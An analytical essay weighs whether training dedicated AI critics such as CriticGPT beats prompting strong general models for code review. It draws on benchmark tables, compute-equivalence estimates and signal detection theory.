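Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on detected bugs, which are natural errors that a rater had already noticed. That is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 90 points. The 69% confidence interval runs from 59.6% to 65.8%. The more common 95% interval would be roughly 57% to 69%, which still excludes 50%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

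The paper also reports a nearly identical figure for a different comparison. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 62.8% of comparisons, again on detected bugs. Together, the two figures suggest that contractors liked ChatGPT's critiques of these bugs about as much as human ones.

The 62.7% reflects both the FSBS search and the training, but a separate experiment on model size did not use the search. The researchers trained a family of GPT-4-type models and expressed each one's size as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. At every size they tested, CriticGPT (RL only) missed substantially fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, and contractors substantially preferred its critiques of the code containing them. ChatGPT's miss rate also fell as the models grew.

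The advantage of training appears consistently across model sizes, which strengthens the case for it. If the advantage had appeared only in small models, a developer could reasonably expect it to disappear in the next large one.

### Where the factor of 30 comes from

The estimate extends ChatGPT's trend until its miss rate is as low as CriticGPT's. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute lowers ChatGPT's miss rate by *b* percentage points, and that critique training lowers it by *d* points without any increase in size. Multiplying the compute by a factor *k* lowers the miss rate by *b* × log₁₀ *k*. For that to equal *d*,

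$$b \log_{10} k = d \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 10^{d/b}$$

A factor of 30 corresponds to *d*/*b* ≈ 1.48, so critique training had about the same effect as one and a half tenfold increases in compute. For example, if each tenfold increase cut the miss rate by 10 percentage points, the training would have cut it by about 15.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues call a factor like this a compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 30 times as much would have cost about $1.5 billion at the same prices. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run. This comparison understates CriticGPT's cost because it leaves out what OpenAI paid its contractors for several months of inserting bugs and rating critiques. The difference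 is so large, though, that including their wages probably wouldn't change which option was cheaper.

The larger model would have been more useful for other things, though. Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain applies to one task and doesn't measure overall usefulness. In their most extreme example, they estimate that fine-tuning InstructGPT improved its instruction following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. A 30-fold gain on the task a model was trained for isn't surprising by comparison.

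### How far to trust the estimate

McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. Because the ratio *d*/*b* is an exponent, small errors in the slope change the result a lot. The factor of 30 would fall to 15 if *b* were 25% larger and rise to 93 if it were 25% smaller. The estimate also depends on ChatGPT's trend continuing well past the largest model the researchers tested. A miss rate can't fall below zero, so a straight line has to flatten eventually, which would make the factor larger. A new training method could steepen the line and make the factor smaller.

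The choice of bugs is a more serious problem, because CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on bugs unlike those it had trained on. The researchers found that CriticGPT (RL only) had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the production ChatGPT, though it did better than the version of ChatGPT trained with similar compute. By that measure the equivalent factor could be below 1, meaning that the larger general model would already be ahead. The 30-fold figure therefore applies to inserted bugs, not to bug-finding in general.

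The estimate also applies to only one company's training pipeline and one prompt. It is the size ChatGPT would need to be if OpenAI changed nothing else, but someone using a prompted critic can change other things. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, more than a 26-fold increase in compute would have. The gain was smaller on other benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks involved critiques, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, prompting can sometimes produce gains of this size, and the estimate doesn't show how much a better prompt would have reduced CriticGPT's lead.

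### How long a 30-fold lead lasts

General models improve even without more compute, because developers find more efficient ways to train them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of general ability. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the time *t* in years before a general model could make up a factor of 30 with no extra compute is

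$$6^t = 30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 30}{\ln 6} \approx 1.9$$

This calculation is rough, and the sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient training methods, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Other researchers have reached quite different figures by measuring different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an improvement of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

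| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to make up a factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 1.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50× | 10 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 10 months |

All of these times assume that developers keep compute constant, but they have been increasing it. Ho and colleagues' scale can account for that growth too. On that scale, 30 times more compute with unchanged methods adds about 0.168 × ln 30 ≈ 0.57 points. The best models gained around 0.55 points a year from all causes, so the lead would last about one year.

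Actual models show a similar pattern. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, so a version with 30 times the compute should have scored about 2.17. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 2.16 at its highest setting. OpenAI released it in September 2024, less than three months after announcing CriticGPT. GPT-5, released the following year, scored 2.65.

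General ability and skill at finding bugs are different, and nobody has run CriticGPT's original test on these later models. Still, CriticGPT would probably not keep its lead over them. Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

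Supporters of critique training reasonably reply that developers can repeat it on each new base model. A general model might outperform last year's trained critic and still do worse than this year's. OpenAI did something like this when it trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for code review. Developers may also be able to reuse some of the old ratings, since CriticGPT's training set combined critiques from models of many versions and sizes.

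The reply works only if training still adds about as much when the base models are better. CriticGPT's results support that up to the size of GPT-4, but they don't show what happens with larger models. A stronger base model will catch more of the old inserted bugs before training, which leaves less for training to improve. Contractors would then have to invent harder bugs and rate critiques that are harder to check. That could make each round of training more expensive than the last, even if computing stayed cheap.

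### New skill or existing knowledge

How well the advantage holds up also depends on whether training taught GPT-4 to find bugs it couldn't find before, or only to mention bugs it could already recognise. Better instructions might get it to mention bugs it already recognises without training, but no prompt would fully replace training that taught it to find new ones.

Some evidence on this comes from discriminators, the classifiers that McAleese and colleagues trained to spot tampered code. They gave the discriminators a lot of extra training data to make them as accurate as possible. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

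So the critics did more than restate a discriminator's output in words. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to elicit what a model has learned.

The 54% doesn't prove that critique training taught a new skill. The paper gives no figure for prompted ChatGPT on the same cases, and ChatGPT might have caught many of the same bugs. The two tasks also differ, because a discriminator must give a single probability, while a critic can write several paragraphs, work through the code as it goes and list five possible problems, one of which is the bug.

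*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) provides clearer evidence because it tests the same model before and after each stage of training. The 30-billion-parameter model reads the full record of work by a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) and judges whether the agent solved its task. Hu and Chong first fine-tuned the model on analyses written by GPT-5.5, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the results of software tests.

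| Version | Verdicts correct | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Before training, the model almost never labeled an agent's attempt a failure, and nearly a tenth of its replies didn't follow the required format. Supervised fine-tuning fixed both problems and improved accuracy, but only to the level a model would reach by always answering "success", since about 66% of the test cases were successes.

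Reinforcement learning, by contrast, led the model to recognise many more of the successes and slightly more of the failures. If the model had merely become less likely to report failure, it would have recognised more successes but fewer failures. Hu and Chong's result therefore looks like a real improvement in judgement, although it concerns yes-or-no verdicts, and they haven't yet compared their model with larger prompted ones.

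If critique training teaches something general, it might also help a model write better code. *Critique-Coder* (2025) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model by mixing practice at judging solutions into its reinforcement learning. The model scored 2.4 points higher on a programming benchmark than one trained only to solve problems, and 4.0 points higher on average on four logic tasks. A model trained only on critiques did worse than one given ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model learned more than how to format a critique.

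### Later trained critics against larger prompted models

A fair test of whether training can replace scale compares a small trained critic with a larger prompted one. Several later projects have done this, but none rewarded critics according to human preferences, as OpenAI did. Their results are evidence about training critics in general, and only indirectly about CriticGPT's method.

Xie and colleagues ran the comparison most similar to the CriticGPT one. They trained a critic, CTRL, from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and compared it with GPT-4o, a stronger general model that they only prompted. To train CTRL, they first had the model write critiques using test results, then fine-tuned it to produce those critiques without seeing the results. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a critique if the revised program passed every test. The table shows the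 percentage of correct programs after one round of critique and revision on two sets of programming problems.

| Code written by | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.9 | 30.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 8.4 | 32.1 |
| | GPT-4o, prompted | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| | CTRL | **11.8** | **33.2** |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 20.2 | **35.4** |
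| | GPT-4o, prompted | 21.0 | 34.8 |
| | CTRL | **23.0** | 33.4 |

CTRL beat GPT-4o in three of the four comparisons. On CodeContests, where Qwen wrote the code, supervised fine-tuning alone gave the same 8.4% success rate as the prompted Qwen critic, so the gain came from reinforcement learning. CTRL's lead over GPT-4o also grew with more rounds. After five, CTRL had raised the success rate to 16.2%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o.

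In the first of those rounds, however, CTRL came out ahead because its critiques led Qwen to break a correct program in 0.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o's. The two were about equal at getting wrong programs fixed, with CTRL's critiques leading to corrections in 4.7% of cases and GPT-4o's in 4.9%. Someone who reads critiques to decide whether a program works would value the lower rate of broken programs, but it doesn't show that CTRL finds more bugs.

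The exception is LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o writing the code, where CTRL did worse than both prompted GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen model it started from. Xie and colleagues had trained CTRL only on Qwen's programs, and what it learned evidently didn't carry over to every other combination of code-writing model and problem.

A commercial bug finder shows the same difficulty more plainly. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, describe how the companies Cognition and Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train an open model to find bugs in code changes. Most of the reward came from matching bugs that programmers had later fixed. The developers compared the model's F1 score with that of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6:

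| Test bugs | Gap behind Opus before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the training bugs | 0.09 | 0 |
| From Cognition's own code | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Training closed the whole gap on familiar kinds of bugs and about two fifths of it on unfamiliar ones. The developers sell the model and reported these figures themselves, but they have little reason to exaggerate its weakness on unfamiliar bugs. They value the model mainly because it runs about ten times faster than the frontier models.

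*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) reports better results than prompted reviewers on eight programming benchmarks. But Cao and He trained the critic together with the model that writes the code, so the results can't be attributed to the critic alone.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, compared the largest difference in size. They trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents every five or ten steps. The critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then trained the smaller one on pairs of its own critiques, in which an AI judge had picked the better and the worse. The critics were supposed to point out mistakes and suggest a direction without writing any code. These are the percentages of 500 real software issues that two of the agents resolved:

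| Critic | Qwen3-32B agent | Qwen3-Next-80B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| 4B model, prompted | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| 4B model, trained | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 26.8% | 38.2% |

Training clearly improved the small critic. With a third agent, GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained 4B critic lowered the success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it to 34.8%. Some of the improvement was in basic competence. The untrained 8B model followed the required format in only 43% of its critiques, and 19% contained invented commands. After fine-tuning, those figures were 86% and zero.

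Prompted Opus remained far ahead with both Qwen agents, but an agent cost $0.17 to $0.27 per issue with Opus, compared with $0.03 to $0.04 with the fine-tuned 8B critic. For a company reviewing thousands of changes a day, that saving could easily justify the training.

The instructions also limited Opus's help. When Gandhi and colleagues let it suggest specific code, the Qwen3-32B agent's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%. Part of that increase came from Opus solving the problem itself. In 23 of 50 sampled issues with advice every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic. But changing the prompt added 13.8 percentage points without any training, more than twice the 5.6 points that the agent gained from the trained 4B critic.

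## Second view: a strong model with good instructions, context and tools is enough

On this view, a developer who wants a better critic should take the best general model available, tell it clearly what to look for, and let it read and run the surrounding code. Training the model on critiques might help too, but less than these steps do, and the developer would have to repeat the training for each new model.

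Some evidence for this view comes from the CriticGPT paper itself. Prompted ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did, even though the way contractors chose those bugs probably put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. CriticGPT caught even more, but its training improved a critic that was already useful.

### What context and tools add

In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described several ways to improve a general model's reviews. Developers can tell it which problems to report, give it the whole code repository, let it use tools, and finally train it further. The first three don't change the model's weights.

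Trębacz and colleagues reported that GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess about the rest of the code. It may warn that a value could be missing when another file already checks for that, or fail to notice that other code still uses a renamed function's old name. With repository access, the model can look these things up, and if it can run the code, it can test a suspicion before reporting it. This would explain why GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it had both, before any dedicated review training.

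Other evidence suggests that extra context can make reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight frontier models on 350 code changes from open-source projects and checked how many of the problems raised by human reviewers each model found. Given only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of them. All eight did worse when Kumar added the contents of the changed files, and worse again with wider context from the repository. Organising the extra material by function and by imports between files didn't prevent the decline.

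The two results may be compatible. Kumar decided in advance what each model would see, while OpenAI's reviewer could search the repository for what it needed. A long prompt of mostly irrelevant code could easily distract a model from the change. OpenAI's reviewer could also run code, which may explain more of its improvement than the extra reading does. Kumar's scoring would also give a model no credit for using the context to find a real problem that no human reviewer had mentioned. Still, Kumar's result is a good reason not to assume that more context is always better.

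Developers can also let a model use more tokens on a review without training it further. Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model trained to review code, could use per review, and measured how many known problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it caught a large share of the severe problems. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms. Reducing the tokens hurt its reviews of model-written code more than its reviews of human-written code. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether longer reviews also found new ones.

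### GPT-5 against GPT-5-Codex

The main objection to the second view comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which dedicated training improved the reviewer further. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for software work, including code review. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced software engineers rated the correctness and importance of the models' comments on recent commits (recorded code changes) from popular open-source projects. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's charts. The third is the remaining share of comments, assuming that none counted as both incorrect and high-impact.

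| Share of comments | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 13.7% | 4.4% |
| High-impact | about 39% | about 52% |
| Correct but less important | about 47% | about 44% |

GPT-5 made roughly one incorrect comment for every three high-impact ones, and GPT-5-Codex made one for every twelve. Most of the improvement came from fewer incorrect comments, since the share of correct but less important comments barely changed.

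These percentages don't show which model found more bugs, because that also depends on how many comments each one wrote per change. Suppose GPT-5 wrote 100 comments, 39 of them high-impact. GPT-5-Codex would need 75 comments to match that, and if it wrote fewer, it would report fewer important findings despite its better percentages. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted modestly lower recall in the deployed reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, so it doesn't necessarily find more bugs.

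A small test by a company that sells automated code review suggests that recall stayed about the same. CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex* (2025) compared the two models on 25 difficult code changes, each with one known defect:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Known defects found | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Comments written | 79 | 54 |
| Comments that addressed the known defect | 34.2% | 46.3% |

A difference of one defect in 25 could easily be chance. The reduction in comments is more informative, and both models wrote a similar number of comments that addressed the known defect (27 and 25). CodeRabbit had a commercial interest in the result because it was announcing GPT-5-Codex as part of its product. Although it was pleased with the trained reviewer, it didn't rely on training alone. It had also added stricter filtering to the product, and it credits both the filters and the new model with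 making its reviews less noisy.

### What the comparison can't isolate

GPT-5-Codex differs from GPT-5 in that OpenAI trained it to review code and also to build projects from scratch, add features and tests, debug, and restructure large programs. Practice at debugging would plausibly make a model better at recognising bugs in a review. Trębacz attributed the higher precision to review training "combined with the Codex training", so it is unclear how much a model would gain from review training alone.

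The two models may also have worked under different conditions. OpenAI says GPT-5-Codex searches the codebase and runs tests when it reviews code, but doesn't say in its announcement what GPT-5 could see or run. If GPT-5 had only the changed lines, some of the difference in the table is due to the tools.

Their prompts may also have differed. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex* that GPT-5-Codex had a notably shorter system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request) than other models in OpenAI's command-line coding tool. Willison first called the model a fine-tuned GPT-5, but withdrew that description because OpenAI calls it only a "version of GPT-5". That wording doesn't show whether GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 started from the same checkpoint, as CriticGPT and its ChatGPT baseline did.

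OpenAI also does not say where the reward came from. Trębacz said the aim was for the model to highlight problems that somebody would want fixed, and that developers' reactions could supply further training signals. The reward could have come from human ratings, tests, later bug fixes or a mixture of these. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about RLHF on critiques, even if review training caused most of the improvement.

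A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding work, add review training to only one, and give both the same prompt and tools. Without that experiment, the most reasonable interpretation is that dedicated training for software work, including review, reduced false claims in a model that was already a capable reviewer. This is evidence against the view that a strong model with good instructions, context and tools is enough, but it doesn't show that a developer without OpenAI's resources should train a critic before trying better tools.

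### Adding a second pass

Having models check one another's findings can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's Code Review, introduced in March 2026, runs several agents on a code change at the same time, each looking for a different class of issue. According to Anthropic's documentation, a verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves. The system removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.

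Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. The system reported issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

Anthropic's 1% can't be compared directly with GPT-5-Codex's 4.4% because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI asked engineers to assess comments for a study, while Anthropic counted findings that its engineers marked as wrong during their normal work. A busy engineer may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. Anthropic also gives no recall figure, so a system that reported only obvious bugs could achieve the same result. Anthropic's system is expensive, generally costing $15 to $25 per review, and each review takes about 20 minutes.

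The delivery company DoorDash published a more detailed test of prompted reviewers. In its two-stage system, a "scout" model reads a code change and flags suspicious areas, then a reviewer model investigates the strongest leads and drops those that don't hold up. DoorDash ran different combinations of models on 105 of its past code changes and compared them with models that did the whole review in one pass.

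To decide which findings were real, DoorDash combined annotations from the engineers who wrote the code with the verdicts of an AI judge. Its staff re-examined the evidence by hand where these disagreed, and found that the engineers had often missed valid problems or accepted weak claims. The scores give more weight to serious problems: 4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low severity. If a critic finds *f* of the *n* known problems at each severity *s*, with weight *w*, then

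$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_s w_s f_s}{\sum_s w_s n_s}$$

The known problems are the real findings DoorDash had collected for these changes. A bug that nobody found doesn't count as a miss, so true recall is probably lower than these figures:

| Scout | Reviewer | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.8% | 20.2% | $0.65 |
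| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 32.9% | $5.06 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.0% | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 65.2% | $3.81 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 30.7% | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 19.9% | $5.95 |

The best recent evidence for the second view comes from pairing a reviewer model with a scout model. With Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, adding a Sonnet 4.6 scout raised recall from 20.2% to 53.6% and lowered precision by less than three points. Neither model was trained for this purpose. With Kimi K2.6 (an open Chinese model) as the scout in both setups, replacing Opus with the stronger Fable 5, which a developer can do in an afternoon, improved both precision and recall.

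But a second stage doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 had lower weighted recall with a scout than without one, although it reported more real findings (276 compared with 164). The additional findings must have been mostly minor or repeated. DoorDash's production system, which uses Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, got most of its lead from medium and low-severity problems. It found 52.8% of the high and critical ones, compared with 51.7% for a single pass by GPT-5.5, at about five times the cost. It did find more of the critical problems (62.5% compared with 37.5%), but there were only 40 of those.

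DoorDash also let the tools and context vary between configurations, so the table compares whole systems and not just models. None of these systems included a critic trained specifically for review. The results show how well general models can perform when arranged well, but not whether a trained critic would do better in the same two-stage system.

Another reason not to call these models untrained is that, according to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, which learned both tasks. If developers include review training in the models they sell for general coding, anyone who prompts one benefits from that training without paying for it separately. This supports the second view as practical advice, since most users won't need to train anything, but it gives less support to the view as a claim about where the skill comes from.

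### Whether stronger models review better

The second view also depends on general models getting better at review as they get better at other things. They often do, as Fable 5's results suggest, but not reliably. In DoorDash's test, Opus 4.8 had much lower recall with Sonnet 5 as its scout than with the older Sonnet 4.6. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports that the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently beat Sonnet 4.6 at code review across three test conditions, and that the two models ranked in the same order on a separate public benchmark.

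Qodo, another company that sells code review, found that GPT-5.6 caught about the same proportion of real issues as GPT-5.5 but raised fewer false alarms. CodeRabbit saw a similar change when it moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex, but Qodo was comparing successive general models. Fewer false alarms with the same recall could therefore come from review training or from a newer general model.

Even a frontier model can do harm as a reviewer when it has no tools. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a finished program, either the original or a revised version. The researchers then ran hidden tests on that program.

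| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had passed. A reviewer that could run the code might have noticed when a correction broke a working program. When Opus reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three, so the number that passed did not change.

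The rise from 71.6% to 89.7% in the table may have little to do with critique. Opus solved 91.4% of the problems when it wrote the programs itself, so it could have produced most of that rise by ignoring GPT-5.5's draft and starting again. Using Opus alone also cost less, at $0.23 per problem compared with $0.44 for the pair. Xiang and colleagues' results can help someone choose which model should write and which should review, but they don't show how well either model explains a bug to a person.

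### Judging work that nobody can run

Most of the evidence for the second view concerns code, where a critic can look up a definition or run a test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on judging AI safety research proposals, where those tools are of little use. They asked models which of two proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers.

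People also find this hard. The researchers who supplied the preferences scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

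The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of agents, did about as well as guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. 92 pairs are also too few to rank the models with any confidence.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models' judgments depended too much on how closely each one answered it. It seems better instructions could partly correct this, and the researchers expect future models to close the gap.

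Choosing between proposals differs from writing a critique, and a model might describe a proposal's weaknesses well but weigh them badly. Baig and colleagues also didn't test a model trained on researchers' preferences, so their results don't favour training over prompting. But the results do weaken the assumption that a model which improves at coding will improve at every kind of review. A developer who wants a critic for research plans can't rely on code-review results, and has no test suite for checking the critic's objections.

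## Third view: training mainly changes how readily a critic reports a problem

On the third view, training on critiques mostly teaches a critic to leave out doubtful findings. Such a critic will usually make fewer false claims, and readers may prefer it, even if it is no better at recognising bugs. If so, a developer could get much the same improvement by telling a general model to report only the problems it is sure of.

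OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT gives this view some support. OpenAI said contractors preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems, which a more cautious critic would leave out.

### Caution and ability

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates ability from caution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that check other models' work. Ability, called sensitivity, is how well the checker distinguishes flawed work from sound work. Caution, called the criterion, is how much evidence of a problem the checker needs before it rejects the work.

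Suppose a critic flags a share *H* of the buggy programs it reads and a share *F* of the correct ones. The function *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity *d*′ and the criterion *c* are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *d*′ means the critic is better at telling buggy programs from correct ones, and a higher *c* means it reports problems less readily. The formulas assume that the critic's evidence varies equally for both kinds of program. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal variance.

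In this invented example, the critics read 100 buggy programs and 100 correct ones:

| Invented example | Buggy flagged | Correct flagged | Precision | Recall | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted critic | 84 | 50 | 63% | 84% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Same critic, told to be cautious | 50 | 16 | 76% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Better critic | 84 | 16 | 84% | 84% | 2 | 0 |

The cautious instruction raises precision from 63% to 76% without making the critic any better at telling buggy programs from correct ones, so someone who measured only precision would wrongly think the critic had improved.

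A critic's precision-recall curve shows the precision and recall it reaches at different levels of caution. Telling a critic to be more cautious moves it along its curve, while the better critic in the table is on a higher curve. The disagreement is about whether training moves a critic along its curve or onto a higher one, and a single score for each critic isn't enough to tell which.

Researchers can draw a whole curve from one set of reviews if the critic gives each finding a confidence rating. As *LLMs as Signal Detectors* explains, each confidence level gives another point on the curve. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, counting only findings rated 5 gives a cautious operating point, and counting those rated 4 or 5 gives a less cautious one.

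### CriticGPT became more cautious

The best evidence for the third view is that CriticGPT (RL only) could be less comprehensive than the production ChatGPT on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was because CriticGPT had become more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall, and because it had received less training than ChatGPT.

The ratings probably encouraged this caution. Contractors had instructions to favour concise critiques without nitpicks, so the reward model could learn to give higher scores to critiques that made fewer claims, and such critiques are less likely to mention any given bug.

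Caution doesn't explain all of the lost recall, though, because CriticGPT had also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic that had only become more cautious would drop its least certain findings of every type. Instructing it to report more would bring those findings back, but the same instruction might not recover a type of error that a critic no longer checked for.

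The FSBS search recovered some of the lost comprehensiveness. On detected bugs, across its four length settings, more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims. The researchers don't know which balance between the two is best for training a chatbot. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of ratings with each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive.

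### Changing caution with instructions

The third view also depends on instructions being able to change a critic's caution, and they clearly can. In the talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described telling GPT-5 to report every possible issue in a code change, which gave high recall and low precision. Telling it to report only serious bugs that the developer would surely want to fix had the opposite effect. Trębacz and colleagues also steered their trained reviewers this way, so instructions can still change a critic's caution after training.

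*Represented but misread* (2026) tested, on a different task, how far a prompt changes caution alone. Models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the stated share made the models readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never made them less ready. The criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while *d*′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the other 24 comparisons the criterion didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Prompts therefore mostly have the effect the third view implies, but some models barely respond to them.

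Developers can also make a critic more cautious by accident. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that the model may score lower on recall than its predecessors if a team keeps its old review prompt. If the prompt includes a phrase like "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", Opus 4.8 may follow it more faithfully than earlier models did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but not report those it considers too minor. Precision usually rises and measured recall can fall, even though the model did better on both in Anthropic's internal tests.

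Results in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) fit this pattern. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the older Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. The newer Opus 4.8 found only 13% of the issues, but 16% of its comments matched one. Someone comparing recall alone would conclude that Opus 4.8 was much worse at review than Opus 4.6.

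The developers of OpenCodeReview also built a review system with a step that removes comments the code change directly contradicts. Across several models, it reached 25% to 38% precision and 12% to 20% recall. Its precision was well above that of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at similar or better recall, so a developer can sometimes get a better tradeoff between precision and recall without training a model.

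### How much a score depends on the threshold

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much a prompted reviewer's score changes with the model, the instructions or the rule for counting a flag. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions for two standard sets of programming problems. Dong tested the reviewers on 110 defective programs, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests, and on 150 programs that passed both.

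OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra read each program eight times, and graded each problem it found as either blocking or advisory. A program counted as flagged if any of the eight readings included a blocking problem. Dong then replaced the reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the one that wrote the code, and later recounted both models' results with advisory findings included:

| What counts as a flag | Reviewer | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
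|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking findings only | GPT-5.6-terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding | GPT-5.6-terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
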